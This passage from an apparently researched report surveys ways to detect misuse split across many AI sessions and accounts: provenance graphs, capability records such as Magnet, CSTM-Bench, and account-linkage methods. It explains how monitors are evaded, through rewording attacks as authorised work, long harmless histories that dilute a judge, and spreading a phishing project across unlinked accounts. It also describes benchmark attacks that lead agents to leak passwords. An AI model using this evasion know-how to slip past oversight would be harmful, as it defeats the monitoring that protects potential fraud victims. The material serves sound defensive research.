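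HOLMES depends on rules for known techniques. Other systems learn what harmless activity looks like and flag departures from it. *Kairos* (2023) describes one that gives every arrow in the graph an anomaly score and builds a short summary graph around the suspicious ones. The system needs no knowledge of earlier attacks, and *Kairos* reports that it outperformed the best existing systems.

Many such systems have near-perfect published results. Later studies give several reasons not to expect the same performance in use.

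The way researchers label their data can inflate a detector's measured accuracy. Bilot and Pasquier explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) that some earlier studies counted every node within two steps of an attack as malicious. Suppose an attack involves 50 nodes, and another 4,950 harmless nodes are within two steps of them. Under this rule, a detector that flags 4,000 of the harmless nodes and none of the attack nodes has 100% precision and 80% recall. If only the attack nodes are labelled malicious, both are zero. When Bilot, Pasquier and their collaborators checked the DARPA data by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

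The DARPA attacks may also be too easy to find. Bilot and Pasquier describe Velox, a simple model that examines one arrow at a time. It uses the file paths, commands and network addresses at each end to predict the operation between them, and a badly wrong prediction suggests an attack. Velox detected attacks as well as Orthrus, a much heavier system from the same research that also learns from neighbouring nodes. If names and commands are enough to reveal an attack, success on this data is weak evidence that tracing long chains of causes is useful. Bilot and Pasquier cite other work that found artificial background activity and overly conspicuous attacks in these collections.

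Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from a technology company's customers. The detectors' average AUC was 0.61 on a real attack that used cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 on a real theft of information, not far above chance. The thief had broken in before anyone collected the training data, so the detectors learned some of the theft as normal behaviour. Training on one machine and testing on another lowered the average AUC by about 27%.

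The results can vary widely between attacks. In a staged attack on a Windows machine, Kairos flagged 42 of 44 malicious nodes, but also 2,821 of 23,573 harmless ones. In the real theft, it flagged two of 16 malicious nodes and 5,320 harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues had adapted Kairos to flag single nodes, so these figures may understate how well its summary graphs work.

A detector can catch an attack even when its recall per node is low. In the mining attack, Orthrus flagged an average of 18 nodes, half of them malicious. An analyst might well have discovered the attack from those nine, although more than 31,000 other malicious nodes went unflagged. In the theft, all 16 nodes that Orthrus flagged were harmless.

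An alert may also give an analyst too little information. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* that several systems detected attacks without showing enough about the processes involved to support an investigation. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) adds that a security team cannot learn from a detection score how often alerts will arrive, how quickly the system will detect a campaign, or whether its threshold will still work over a longer period.

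### What companies want from these systems

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten security managers. All ten considered provenance systems more effective than conventional detectors, mainly because the graphs make alerts easier to understand. Four had already adopted such systems. The main obstacle was the resources the systems need. One manager had tried to analyse 1,200 machines, but the server ran out of memory after 40.

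The researchers then asked security engineers what they would accept, and ran three systems on data from more than 300 machines at schools, factories and other organisations. ProvDetector and UNICORN, like Kairos, learn normal behaviour.

| Measure | Most common answer | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per machine per day | Under 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| Nodes in the graph for each alarm | Under 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
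| Server memory per machine | Under 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |

UNICORN raised few alarms, but each one came with the whole graph for the analyst to examine. ProvDetector produced far too many graphs, though each was short. At 12.1 alarms per machine per day, HOLMES would produce about 3,600 a day for 300 machines. Dong and colleagues rebuilt HOLMES from its published rules, and their version also raised 14 to 37 alarms a day on single machines in DARPA data, so the rebuilding may partly explain why their results differ from the original ones.

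Recording the events also slows machines down. The engineers wanted logging to slow a machine by less than 3%, but even the lightest of three common logging programs slowed a web server by about 15% on average. An AI provider would avoid most of this slowdown because it already handles every request and answer. Analysing them could still be slow. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) note in *Carbon Filter* that provenance methods can take more than a minute to inspect one alert. At one minute each, a million alerts a day would keep about 700 machines busy around the clock.

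### A graph of AI use

On a platform where AI agents run programs and store files, a provider could build a provenance graph in much the same way, with sessions in place of processes. If an agent in one session writes a file and an agent in another reads it, the platform can log both events and connect the sessions, even if they are weeks apart.

Suppose the operator of the fraud project used such agents in one shared workspace. One agent would write the web page, a second would read it and write a matching email, and a third would read the email and write the mailing code. If a monitor flagged the mailing code, a backward trace would lead to the email and the page. A reviewer could then see whether the page belonged to a bakery or imitated a bank. The provider would have no reason to start the trace unless the monitor flagged at least one step.

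Dependency explosion would occur here too. Some agents keep a file of notes that they read at the start of each session and update at the end, which links every session to all the earlier ones. A popular code library would connect thousands of unrelated customers. Weighting links by rarity could help, as it does in NoDoze, because a file that only two accounts have used is much more informative than one that everybody uses.

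Text that leaves the platform and returns provides weaker evidence. If one account submits a 300-word text that the model wrote for another account, the text almost certainly passed between them, but the user it was written for may have published it or sent it to a colleague. A short piece of code is weaker evidence still, since the model may have written nearly the same code for many people. A target's name does not show any flow, since two people who ask about the same bank may both have read about it in the news, or one of them may work there.

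In the original fraud project, the operator uses three accounts and never has to feed any of the model's answers back to it. The operator combines the page, the email text, the mailing code and the hosting instructions on their own computer, so the provider has no record of that step. A trace that starts from the mailing code therefore ends at the request for it.

Computer intrusions can have the same gap. The Monday scan showed the intruder which services the file server was running, but that information passed through the intruder's own machine, so the server's log cannot show that the scan led to Thursday's break-in. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that HOLMES may fail to join steps from separate entry points if no information flows between them. Information flow was still enough in their tests because the intruders did most of their work on monitored machines. The pieces of the fraud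 operator's work depend on each other just as much, but the operator combines them where the provider cannot see.

Without a causal record, the provider can only guess at links from clues such as similar wording, a shared target or pieces that would work well together. It could add these links to the graph, but a trace would become less certain with each one it followed.

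## Keeping a record of what one user has obtained

Suppose the fraud operator had made all four requests from one account. The provider would know that the sessions belonged to one user, but would still have to decide what to record from them. The account might also hold hundreds of unrelated conversations, and nothing in week one would show that the web page would matter in week six.

### Three kinds of record

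The provider could keep a harm score, a selection of suspicious messages, or a list of what the user has obtained.

A harm score reduces the user's history to one number. Such scores already exist for single conversations. Mishra and colleagues score a conversation as it develops instead of judging each turn separately. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes another system, *THRD* (2026), which combines the risks of the latest turn, the earlier conversation and the model's answer into one score that decays over time.

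A score takes almost no storage, but it does not preserve what the user asked for. Suppose a monitor gives every harmless-looking request a score of 0.2. Someone who asks for four versions of a login page reaches a total of 0.8, and so does someone who asks for a login page, an email text, mailing code and hosting. Only the second person has everything needed for the fraud. Isak and Dressman therefore consider a single score the wrong record for this problem. The importance of a request may depend on what the user obtains later, and a score does not keep the details needed to judge it then.

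A selection keeps the text of a limited number of messages, like the 30-request buffer in Brown and colleagues' benchmark. A judge can read these messages together and may notice that they fit together. But a program has to choose which messages to keep before it is clear which will matter, so it may discard one that looks harmless until a later request makes it significant.

A capability list records which components of known attacks the user has obtained, even those that looked harmless at the time. Magnet, the detector Isak and Dressman published in August 2026, keeps such a list.

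### How Magnet works

Magnet builds its record in four steps:

1. Experts divide each attack they want to detect into the capabilities it requires. For phishing, these might be a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
2. A language model reads the AI's outputs from each session, but not the user's requests, and marks the capabilities they supplied. The result is a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each capability on the experts' list.
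3. A program joins the rows with a logical OR, so a capability counts as obtained if any session supplied it. If *v*ⱼ is the row for session *j*, the user's record after *n* sessions is *V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ.
4. The program compares the record with the requirements of each attack. It flags the user if the record contains at least a set fraction of them.

If the fraud project came from one account, the record might develop as follows. The digits stand for the page, the email text, the mailing code and the hosting, in that order.

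| Session | Marks for the session | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: web page | 1000 | 1000 |
| Week 2: a recipe | 0000 | 1000 |
| Week 3: email text | 0100 | 1100 |
| Week 4: mailing code | 0010 | 1110 |
| Week 5: changes to the page | 1000 | 1110 |
| Week 6: hosting | 0001 | 1111 |

If the fraction is set at 75%, Magnet would flag the user in week four, before the request for hosting. At 100%, it would flag them only after the last session supplied the missing piece. The recipe and the second version of the page don't change the record.

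The record is also small, at 25 bytes per user for a list of 200 capabilities. A flag is easy to explain, for example as "three of the four components of a phishing attack". However, a reviewer cannot tell from the record alone whether the model marked the sessions correctly, so the provider would also have to keep the outputs on which the marks are based.

Magnet marks only what a user has already received. *One Turn Too Late* describes a detector that makes a similar check before the model's answer goes out. It looks for the earliest turn at which the next answer would give the user enough to cause harm. The detector works within one conversation, but a provider could apply the same test to a record covering many sessions.

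### Magnet's results

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used the same expert list and the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of the other two judged each session separately. The second used the selection method, which picked the 20 messages whose embeddings were closest to descriptions of the listed capabilities. The model then gave a single verdict on those 20 messages together.

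The table includes F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Selection of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping any record of earlier sessions. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the percentages mean that Magnet detected 126 of 168 attacks, the selection method detected 121, and the detector that judged sessions separately detected 75. A lead of five attacks is too small to show that a capability list is better than a selection.

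The researchers had argued that diluting the attacks with harmless sessions would weaken the selection method, but in their tests dilution had little effect on any of the three detectors. Repetition did more damage when repeated messages filled much of the history, because they left less room in the selection for other parts of the attack. The selection method's recall rose from 59% without repetition to 71% with a moderate amount, then fell to 43% with the most.

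Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73% in the same test. If the marks are right, repetition cannot change a record that a program builds with a logical OR. So the variation probably comes from the model that reads the sessions, which may mark the same material differently between runs.

The test covered only phishing and homemade incendiary devices, which experts had divided into components beforehand. A new kind of attack, or a familiar one divided in an unexpected way, might match none of the listed components. Every session in an attack carried the same user ID, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the detector.

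### Capability and intent

Magnet ignores the user's requests because Isak and Dressman distrust the purposes people state. A monitor has to infer intent from the prompt, where a user can give any explanation. In their phishing test, each request came with an innocent reason, but the answers together still formed a working phishing kit. They argue that outputs and the effects of an agent's actions are much harder to disguise.

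*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) takes the other approach and suggests two ways of tracking intent. A monitor can watch for sudden changes in a session's purpose and for near-copies of requests the model has refused. Both could reveal someone who keeps trying to jailbreak a model. The fraud project would probably show neither sign, since each session has one ordinary purpose and the model has no reason to refuse any request.

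Tracking capability has the opposite weakness, because harmless people obtain the same things as attackers. A bakery that takes orders online might need a login page, a password-reset email, code to send the email, and hosting. Its record would contain every component of the phishing attack. The experts could make the list more specific, for example by requiring a page that imitates another organisation. This would clear the bakery, but not a security firm that sends fake phishing emails to a client's staff with the client's permission.

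Isak and Dressman therefore also recommend tracking intent, as a separate signal with its own threshold. For an approved security firm, a provider could raise the capability threshold and still look for signs of bad intent. *THRD* also assesses both intent and capability within a conversation. One part of the system checks whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and another checks whether an answer could help someone cause harm even if the rules allow it. But the system combines the results into one score, which makes it harder to adjust them separately for different customers.

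### A record that only grows

The OR rule never removes a mark, so the records of harmless users fill up too. A user may have a legitimate need for a component, or the model may mark one by mistake. If each of *k* components turns up innocently in a share *q* of sessions, the probability that a harmless user has all of them after *n* sessions is

*P* = [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]ᵏ

This assumes that the components turn up independently. The table shows the result for four components that each turn up in 0.5% of sessions.

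| Sessions | Chance of having one particular component | Chance of having at least three | Chance of having all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 400 | 87% | 91% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99% | 97% |

Someone who opens two sessions every working day reaches 400 sessions in about 40 weeks. By then, a rule that requires all four components would more likely than not have flagged them.

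Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is high when misuse is rare. If a million harmless users had each opened 40 sessions, the rule would flag about 1,100 of them. The rate also grows with the number of attacks on the list. With 50 attacks, each made up of four different components, about 5% of harmless users would obtain every component of at least one attack within 40 sessions, and about 71% would within 100.

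Lowering the required fraction of components catches more complete campaigns but also flags more harmless users. If the model recognizes each component 90% of the time, a rule that requires all four will catch only 66% of complete campaigns. A rule that requires three will catch 95%, but after 40 sessions it will also flag about 20 times as many harmless users.

In practice, components do not turn up independently, so the false alarms would fall mainly on people in certain jobs, such as web developers.

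Magnet's evaluation provides little evidence about how often a long harmless history would come to look like an attack. The harmless material consisted of failed attacks and conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The dilution test added harmless sessions to attacks, so it measured only whether Magnet can still find an attack in a longer history.

Sun and colleagues also leave this problem out of their tests. They describe an ideal monitor that knows who receives every answer and blocks only the piece that would complete a harmful task. It stops every attack and blocks no harmless requests, but they assume that no harmless user ever obtains a complete set of pieces.

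They also tried one record shared by all users, which accumulates components much faster than one person's record would. A program that recognized every component perfectly used this record to block any request that would complete a set. It stopped every attack but also blocked about 22% of the harmless requests for the same components.

### Expiry and context

A provider could let the marks expire. If each mark lasted 40 sessions, then under the same assumptions as before, a harmless user would have roughly a 3% chance of holding marks for all four components at some point during 400 sessions, compared with 56% if the marks were permanent.

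Expiry makes the record less accurate, because the operator still has the web page after its mark expires. If marks expire after a set number of sessions, a busy user's marks also disappear quickly, which makes the record vulnerable to dilution. Setting the limit in days avoids this, but with a 90-day limit, a harmless user who opens 400 sessions in that time would still have a 56% chance of holding all four components.

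The provider could instead check whether the components belong together. A login page that imitates a particular bank and an email written to that bank's customers are probably parts of one project, while a login page for a bakery and an email for a school newsletter are probably unrelated. A program could store the apparent target alongside each mark, or a model could read the relevant outputs once a record was nearly complete.

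This would require the provider to keep more of its users' text for longer, and would make detection depend on a model's judgement again. Sun and colleagues asked a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 whether small sets of requests completed a harmful task. On 120 sets, its AUC was 0.758. At the threshold that caught every complete set, it also wrongly flagged 48.3% of the other sets. If such a check had the same false positive rate on the 1,100 harmless users in the earlier example, more than 500 of them would still be flagged.

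Context can also mislead the judge model, because the surrounding text it reads to work out what the components are for again includes the user's own explanations.

### Three ways of reading many sessions

In CSTM-Bench, a benchmark published in April 2026, Azarafrooz tested how much such explanations matter. Its scenarios involve AI agents that work for an organisation in roles such as customer support or software deployment. Each agent has a written policy, and in an attack, a series of sessions leads the agent towards breaking it, perhaps by sending passwords to an outside address.

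The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios contain ordinary work. The other half look somewhat like attacks. In one, for example, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request for one more.

Azarafrooz compared three ways of presenting the users' messages to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **Single sessions.** The model judges each session separately, and one suspicious session is enough to flag the whole scenario.
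- **Full log.** The model reads all the messages from all the sessions in order, then gives one verdict.
- **50-item memory.** A program selects up to 50 unusual messages, and the model gives one verdict on those.

To decide which messages are unusual, the program compares them with example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. For a message with embedding *x*, it calculates

*s*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

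where *μ* is the average embedding of the example sentences and Σ describes how they vary around it. The result is large if the message differs from the examples in ways that they rarely differ from each other. The program keeps a message if its distance is greater than that of 90% of the examples. If the memory overflows, the program merges entries that are close in meaning.

Azarafrooz then had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the attack sessions that the single-session judge had flagged so that they looked like authorised work. The model had to keep details such as file names, web addresses and tools, and it did not succeed with every session. The harmless scenarios stayed the same, so the false alarms in the table apply to both the original and the reworded attacks.

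| Method | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on attack-like work, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-item memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Every one of the original attacks contained at least one session that looked suspicious by itself. The single-session judge also had perfect recall partly because it flagged almost anything odd, including 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios.

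After the rewording, the memory did best, catching 19 attacks with three false alarms. Flagging every scenario that either of the other methods flagged would have caught the same number, but with at least 12 false alarms. Five attacks escaped all three methods.

### Why more context did not help

The full log contained everything the single-session judge was given and far more, and it fitted easily within the model's length limit. But the model caught one fewer of the reworded attacks with the full log.

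Although the totals were close, the two methods caught different attacks. With the full log, the model caught five attacks that the single-session judge missed. In these cases, details such as tools and user names recurred across sessions and showed a pattern. But the model missed six other attacks that it had caught when reading the sessions separately. Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution. A suspicious session stands out when the model reads it alone, but among dozens of sessions that look authorised, it can pass for a minor irregularity in routine work.

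The full log also gave the model no independent way to check whether the work was authorised. If the user claims in every session to be running an approved test, reading more sessions only adds more claims of the same kind. This result supports Isak and Dressman's distrust of stated intent. Magnet might be less easily misled because it reads outputs instead of requests, but Azarafrooz did not test it.

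Other research has found that models become worse monitors as the text they review gets longer. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on records of coding agents that took a subtly dangerous action. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Periodic reminders in the text partly solved the problem. The logs in CSTM-Bench were much shorter, so this effect may account for only part of the failure there.

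One possible remedy is to record the facts separately from judging them, as a capability list does. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) on an agent that makes bank transfers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more than 50,000 tokens and rated how suspicious the agent's behaviour was from 1 to 5, harmless and malicious records received nearly the same average score. They then had one model extract the relevant facts in neutral language and another judge only those facts. This widened the gap between the average scores to more than 1.5 points for most of the four violations they tested.

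The method shares some of Magnet's limits. The researchers wrote separate instructions for extracting the facts about each violation, so they had to know in advance what to look for. The neutral language also sometimes removed the context that the judge needed to detect an attack.

### How far to trust the memory's result

The size limit probably doesn't explain why the 50-item memory succeeded. The attack scenarios each contained 22 to 40 messages, so the memory could have held all of them and never had to merge any. Its advantage must have come from the messages it left out, the order of the rest, or the instructions to the model, which Azarafrooz wrote separately for this method. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effects of the selection and the instructions. The experiment also doesn't show how the memory would perform on an account with thousands of messages,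 where the limit would matter.

The results also do not show that the memory would stop attacks in time. The model judged the selected messages only after the scenario had finished. Running it after every message would take a fair amount of computation, because new entries kept changing the order of the memory. On average, only the first 44% of the memory stayed in place from one message to the next, and the model would have to process the rest again.

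The differences between methods are also uncertain because there were only 26 attacks. The 95% confidence interval for recall on the reworded attacks runs from about 54% to 86% for the memory and from 32% to 68% for the full log. Claude models did both the rewording and the judging, so another provider's model might respond differently to the same text. Azarafrooz did not try to improve the instructions for any of the methods.

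Azarafrooz also has a commercial interest in the result, because Azarafrooz recommends a limited memory of this kind and works for Intrinsec AI, which publishes a security tool with a similar design. The paper omits the results of a commercial selection program that Azarafrooz tested on the same scenarios.

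## Deciding which accounts belong to the same operator

A record of what each user has obtained helps little if the provider cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. In the fraud project, the first account would have the web page and the hosting, the second the email text, and the third the mailing code. A rule that flags users with three of the four components would miss all three accounts. The provider has to link these accounts without also linking those of unrelated people.

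### What the keys are worth

Where the law allows, a provider can compare payment cards, phone numbers, device details, network addresses and activity times between accounts. A detail is useful for linking accounts if it is hard for an operator to vary and strangers rarely share it.

| Linking key | Cost of a different one for each account | How often strangers share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Fairly high | Rarely, except in families and firms |
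| Phone number | Moderate | Rarely, except in businesses |
| Device details | Moderate | Sometimes, since many people own the same model |
| Network address | Low | Often |
| Time of sign-up or use | Only delay | Very often |

These ratings are rough, but data from Facebook supports the low rating for network addresses. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) found a few addresses that each served more than 100,000 people a day. The two million malicious accounts it detected had used about 1.2 million addresses. Even phone numbers can mislead. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants in a food court that share a number.

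Statisticians have a standard method for weighing such evidence, which they use to decide whether two records describe the same person. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), compare the records one characteristic at a time. For each characteristic, *m* is the probability that it matches if the records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that it matches if they do not. A match adds log₂(*m*/*u*) bits of evidence, and a difference adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each added bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a widely used linkage program, describes *m* as a measure of reliability and *u* as a measure of coincidence.

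Suppose a provider has estimated these values for three keys:

| Key | True pairs that share it | Other pairs that share it | Bits if shared | Bits if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device details | 90% | 0.1% | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Internet company | 50% | 5% | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Payment card | 90% | 1 in 10 million | +23.1 | −3.3 |

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If 500 operators each hold five accounts, only 5,000 of those pairs have a common operator, or one in 100 million. It therefore takes about 26.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds that a given pair has the same operator. Matching device details and a matching internet company together provide 13.1 bits, which raises the odds only to about 1 to 11,000. If the accounts also shared a card, the odds would rise to about 800 to 1.

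A match on a rare value is stronger evidence that two accounts share an operator than a match on a common one. Fellegi and Sunter show this for surnames, and it also applies to network addresses. If half of all pairs of accounts with the same operator share an address, a match on an address that 10 of a million accounts use adds about 15.6 bits of evidence, while a match on one that 10,000 use adds about 5.6.

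The method sorts pairs of accounts into links, non-links, and possible links that a person has to check. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs to check by hand. The proof holds only if the probabilities are right, but people usually calculate them by assuming that the keys are independent. That assumption can fail, because a couple who share a computer may also share a card and a home network. If half of the unrelated pairs that share a card also share device details, a matching device adds less than one bit of evidence to a matching card, instead of the 9.8 bits calculated under independence.

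An operator can also change *m* on purpose. One person's census records differ because of misspellings or a change of address, but an operator's account records may differ because the operator got a second card for the second account. If a provider estimates *m* from the operators it has caught, the estimate will reflect people who reuse their cards, and the provider will treat different cards as stronger evidence of different owners than they are.

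Linkage programs normally compare only records that already have some detail, or key, in common, because comparing 500 billion pairs would take too long. If an operator varies every key between accounts, the program may never compare those accounts. Pavani and colleagues point out that no later adjustment can recover a pair the program never compared.

### How chains of links merge strangers

After scoring pairs of accounts, the provider has to sort the accounts into groups. The usual method is transitive closure, which puts A, B and C in one group if A links to B and B links to C. Suppose the fraud operator once uses a library computer that a student also uses, and the student shares a payment card with a sister. A program that accepts both links will put the sister's account in the operator's group, although nothing connects her to the operator directly.

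Pavani and colleagues show how a record with little information can cause a false merge. Their program compared three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One had an address in Portland, one had an address in Seattle, and the third had only a name. The third record matched both of the others because nothing in it contradicted them, so the program merged two restaurants in different cities. An account could link strangers in the same way if the provider knows only a common network address for it.

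The danger grows with the number of accounts. Suppose the program falsely links one in every million unrelated pairs, at random. With 10,000 accounts, each account has an average of 0.01 false links, and nearly all groups stay small. With two million, the average rises to two, and chaining puts about 80% of all accounts into a single group.

Something similar happened when Pavani and colleagues tested chaining on five million records. Chaining reduced the share of correct pairs among those their program matched from half to one in 1,000. But on a small collection of research citations, where the individual links were very accurate, chaining greatly improved the results by recovering matches the program had missed.

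One remedy is to check each merger of two groups before accepting it. Pavani and colleagues directly compared up to three typical records from each group and rejected the merger if any pair conflicted. This prevented the collapse on the five million records. On a collection of music records, however, the results were still much worse than with no merging between groups, because too many of the original links were wrong.

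Another remedy is to look at the pattern of links. Two tightly connected groups with a single link between them probably belong to different people. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven ways of forming groups on three artificial datasets and one set of South African medical records. Methods that look for densely connected communities reduced linkage errors by up to 66% compared with chaining. But the researchers adjusted each method using records whose true owners they knew, and an AI provider would rarely have such records for operators who are trying to stay hidden.

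### False accounts on social networks

Social networks have long had to find false accounts, and several have published results. One approach uses friendships. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, assumed that false accounts have few friends among real users. Their program, SybilRank, starts by giving a quantity of trust to some accounts that staff have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

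*T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*)/deg(*u*)

where the sum is over the friends *u* of account *v*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends that *u* has. After enough steps, trust would spread through the whole network in proportion to each account's number of friends. SybilRank stops well before then, when little trust has crossed the few friendships between real and false accounts. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

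The researchers ran SybilRank at Tuenti, a Spanish network with 11 million users, and had people inspect samples from the bottom of the ranking. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. Higher in the ranking, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users. The share of fake accounts that SybilRank missed is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate confidential.

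An AI provider could hardly use this ranking method, because most of its accounts have no friend links to other accounts. It could treat invitations or shared workspaces as links instead, but a customer who works alone would have none and would look fake. Tuenti admitted new members by invitation, so each had at least one link, but the researchers still excluded very recent accounts. The ranking also does not show which fake accounts belong to the same operator.

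A second approach looks for accounts that act together. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) studied spammers who sold "Likes" for Facebook Pages. These spammers need many accounts, which are hard to get, so they reuse them for successive customers. CopyCatch searches for groups of at least *n* accounts that liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short period. The periods for different Pages can be months apart, so a pause between customers does not hide the group. With example limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, a spammer who had already used 1,000 accounts together could add only about three Likes a day to each further Page without being detected.

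Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups of accounts that CopyCatch had caught, and all 22 had produced Likes by deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, spammers had used malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or trickery to act through other people's accounts. CopyCatch had correctly found accounts under common control, but many of them belonged to victims.

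SynchroTrap, the system in Cao and colleagues' 2014 study, extends the idea to logins, photo uploads and other actions that a user can repeat. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a network address or a Page, and happen within a set time of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions:

similarity = matches / (*a* + *b* − matches)

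If one account uploads ten photos, another uploads eight, and six of the uploads match, the two accounts have 12 distinct uploads between them and a similarity of 6/12, or 0.5. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups accounts that are linked directly or through other accounts.

In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, with more than two million accounts in total. Staff who checked samples judged over 99% of the accounts malicious, and Facebook's other methods had missed most of them. This precision was partly due to a minimum group size of 200, which the security team chose because it had found that almost every account in larger groups was malicious.

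### Why patient operators escape

Methods like these suit the large account networks that some AI providers have banned, but the fraud project has only three accounts. If a provider lowered the minimum group size to three, it would flag many legitimate groups, such as families, classes and teams of colleagues.

The accounts also don't act at the same time. Cao and colleagues suggest that spammers' accounts act together because spammers rent machines by the hour and have promised customers a certain number of Likes by a deadline. Someone who wants a web page and an email for their own fraud has no such deadline, and their requests don't involve a common Page or fall within the same hour.

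The researchers calculated a limit on how many accounts could act on one target without becoming too similar. For a week divided into *w* periods, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. With one-hour periods, that is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, so this limit gives no practical protection. They argue more convincingly that spreading the work out would make spam less profitable, but that would not deter an operator who needs only four answers.

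In *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), researchers bought Likes for Pages they had created as bait. Three sellers delivered the Likes in bursts, while a fourth, BoostLikes, added them steadily over the 15 days of observation, much as an ordinary advertising campaign would. A month later, Facebook had closed one of the BoostLikes accounts and between nine and 44 accounts from each of the other three sellers.

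The researchers then sorted accounts into two groups by the Pages they liked. For a campaign by one of the faster sellers, 98% of the accounts in the suspicious group came from the seller. For BoostLikes, only 47% did, because the method also put 588 of 606 ordinary accounts in that group. The mistakes involved popular Pages that both BoostLikes accounts and ordinary accounts had liked. This test did not use the times of the Likes, so it does not isolate the effect of spreading them out over time.

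### Starting from the damage

A provider could instead look first for damage and only then for the accounts involved. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, do this for product ratings. They compare a product's recent ratings with its usual ones, without seeing who wrote them:

*d* = *W*₁(*H*, *R*) − *b*

Here *H* is the recent distribution of ratings, *R* is the usual one, and *W*₁ is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. The constant *b* is the average *W*₁ that chance alone would produce. If six of 30 ratings have moved from four stars to five, *W*₁ is 0.2, and if *b* is 0.15, *d* is 0.05. An account's score is the sum of *d* over every period in which it rated a product, so an account that took part in eight such periods would score 0.4. For an ordinary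 account, positive and negative values should largely cancel out.

Guo and colleagues tested this on real Amazon reviews. They changed some ratings to five stars and assigned those ratings to invented accounts, and they gave each invented account a twin with the same activity but unaltered ratings. When each account was used eight times, the AUC for telling the manipulating accounts from their twins was 0.744. Counting reviews could do no better than chance, because each account had the same number of reviews as its twin.

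However, counting reviews worked better than the new score in a search for invented accounts among 1.68 million real ones. To find half of the invented accounts, an investigator would have had to inspect 907 accounts by counting reviews and 5,144 by using the score, because few real customers had written eight reviews. In a separate simulation, the method separated manipulators from ordinary accounts perfectly when the manipulators' campaign was active a fifth of the time. It did no better than chance when the campaign never stopped, because ordinary accounts could not avoid the distorted periods either.

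The method works only if operators reuse accounts that the platform can follow, and Guo and colleagues exclude single attacks and disposable identities. An AI provider also has no ratings that a split project would distort. But if a hosting company sent the provider a copy of the fraudulent web page, the provider could search its logs for the account that received the page. It would still need a linking key to connect that account to the accounts with the email text and the mailing code.

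### The comparison with banks

American banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. To detect it, banks add up the cash that each person deposits in a day and use software to look for suspicious series of transactions over longer periods and across accounts.

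Banks looking for split deposits have an easier task than AI providers looking for split misuse. A bank can add two $9,000 deposits together without knowing what the customer plans to do with the money, but an AI provider has no common unit for adding a web page to an email. The law also requires banks to check who their customers are. And because splitting deposits to avoid reporting requirements is itself illegal, a bank does not have to find out what the money was for.

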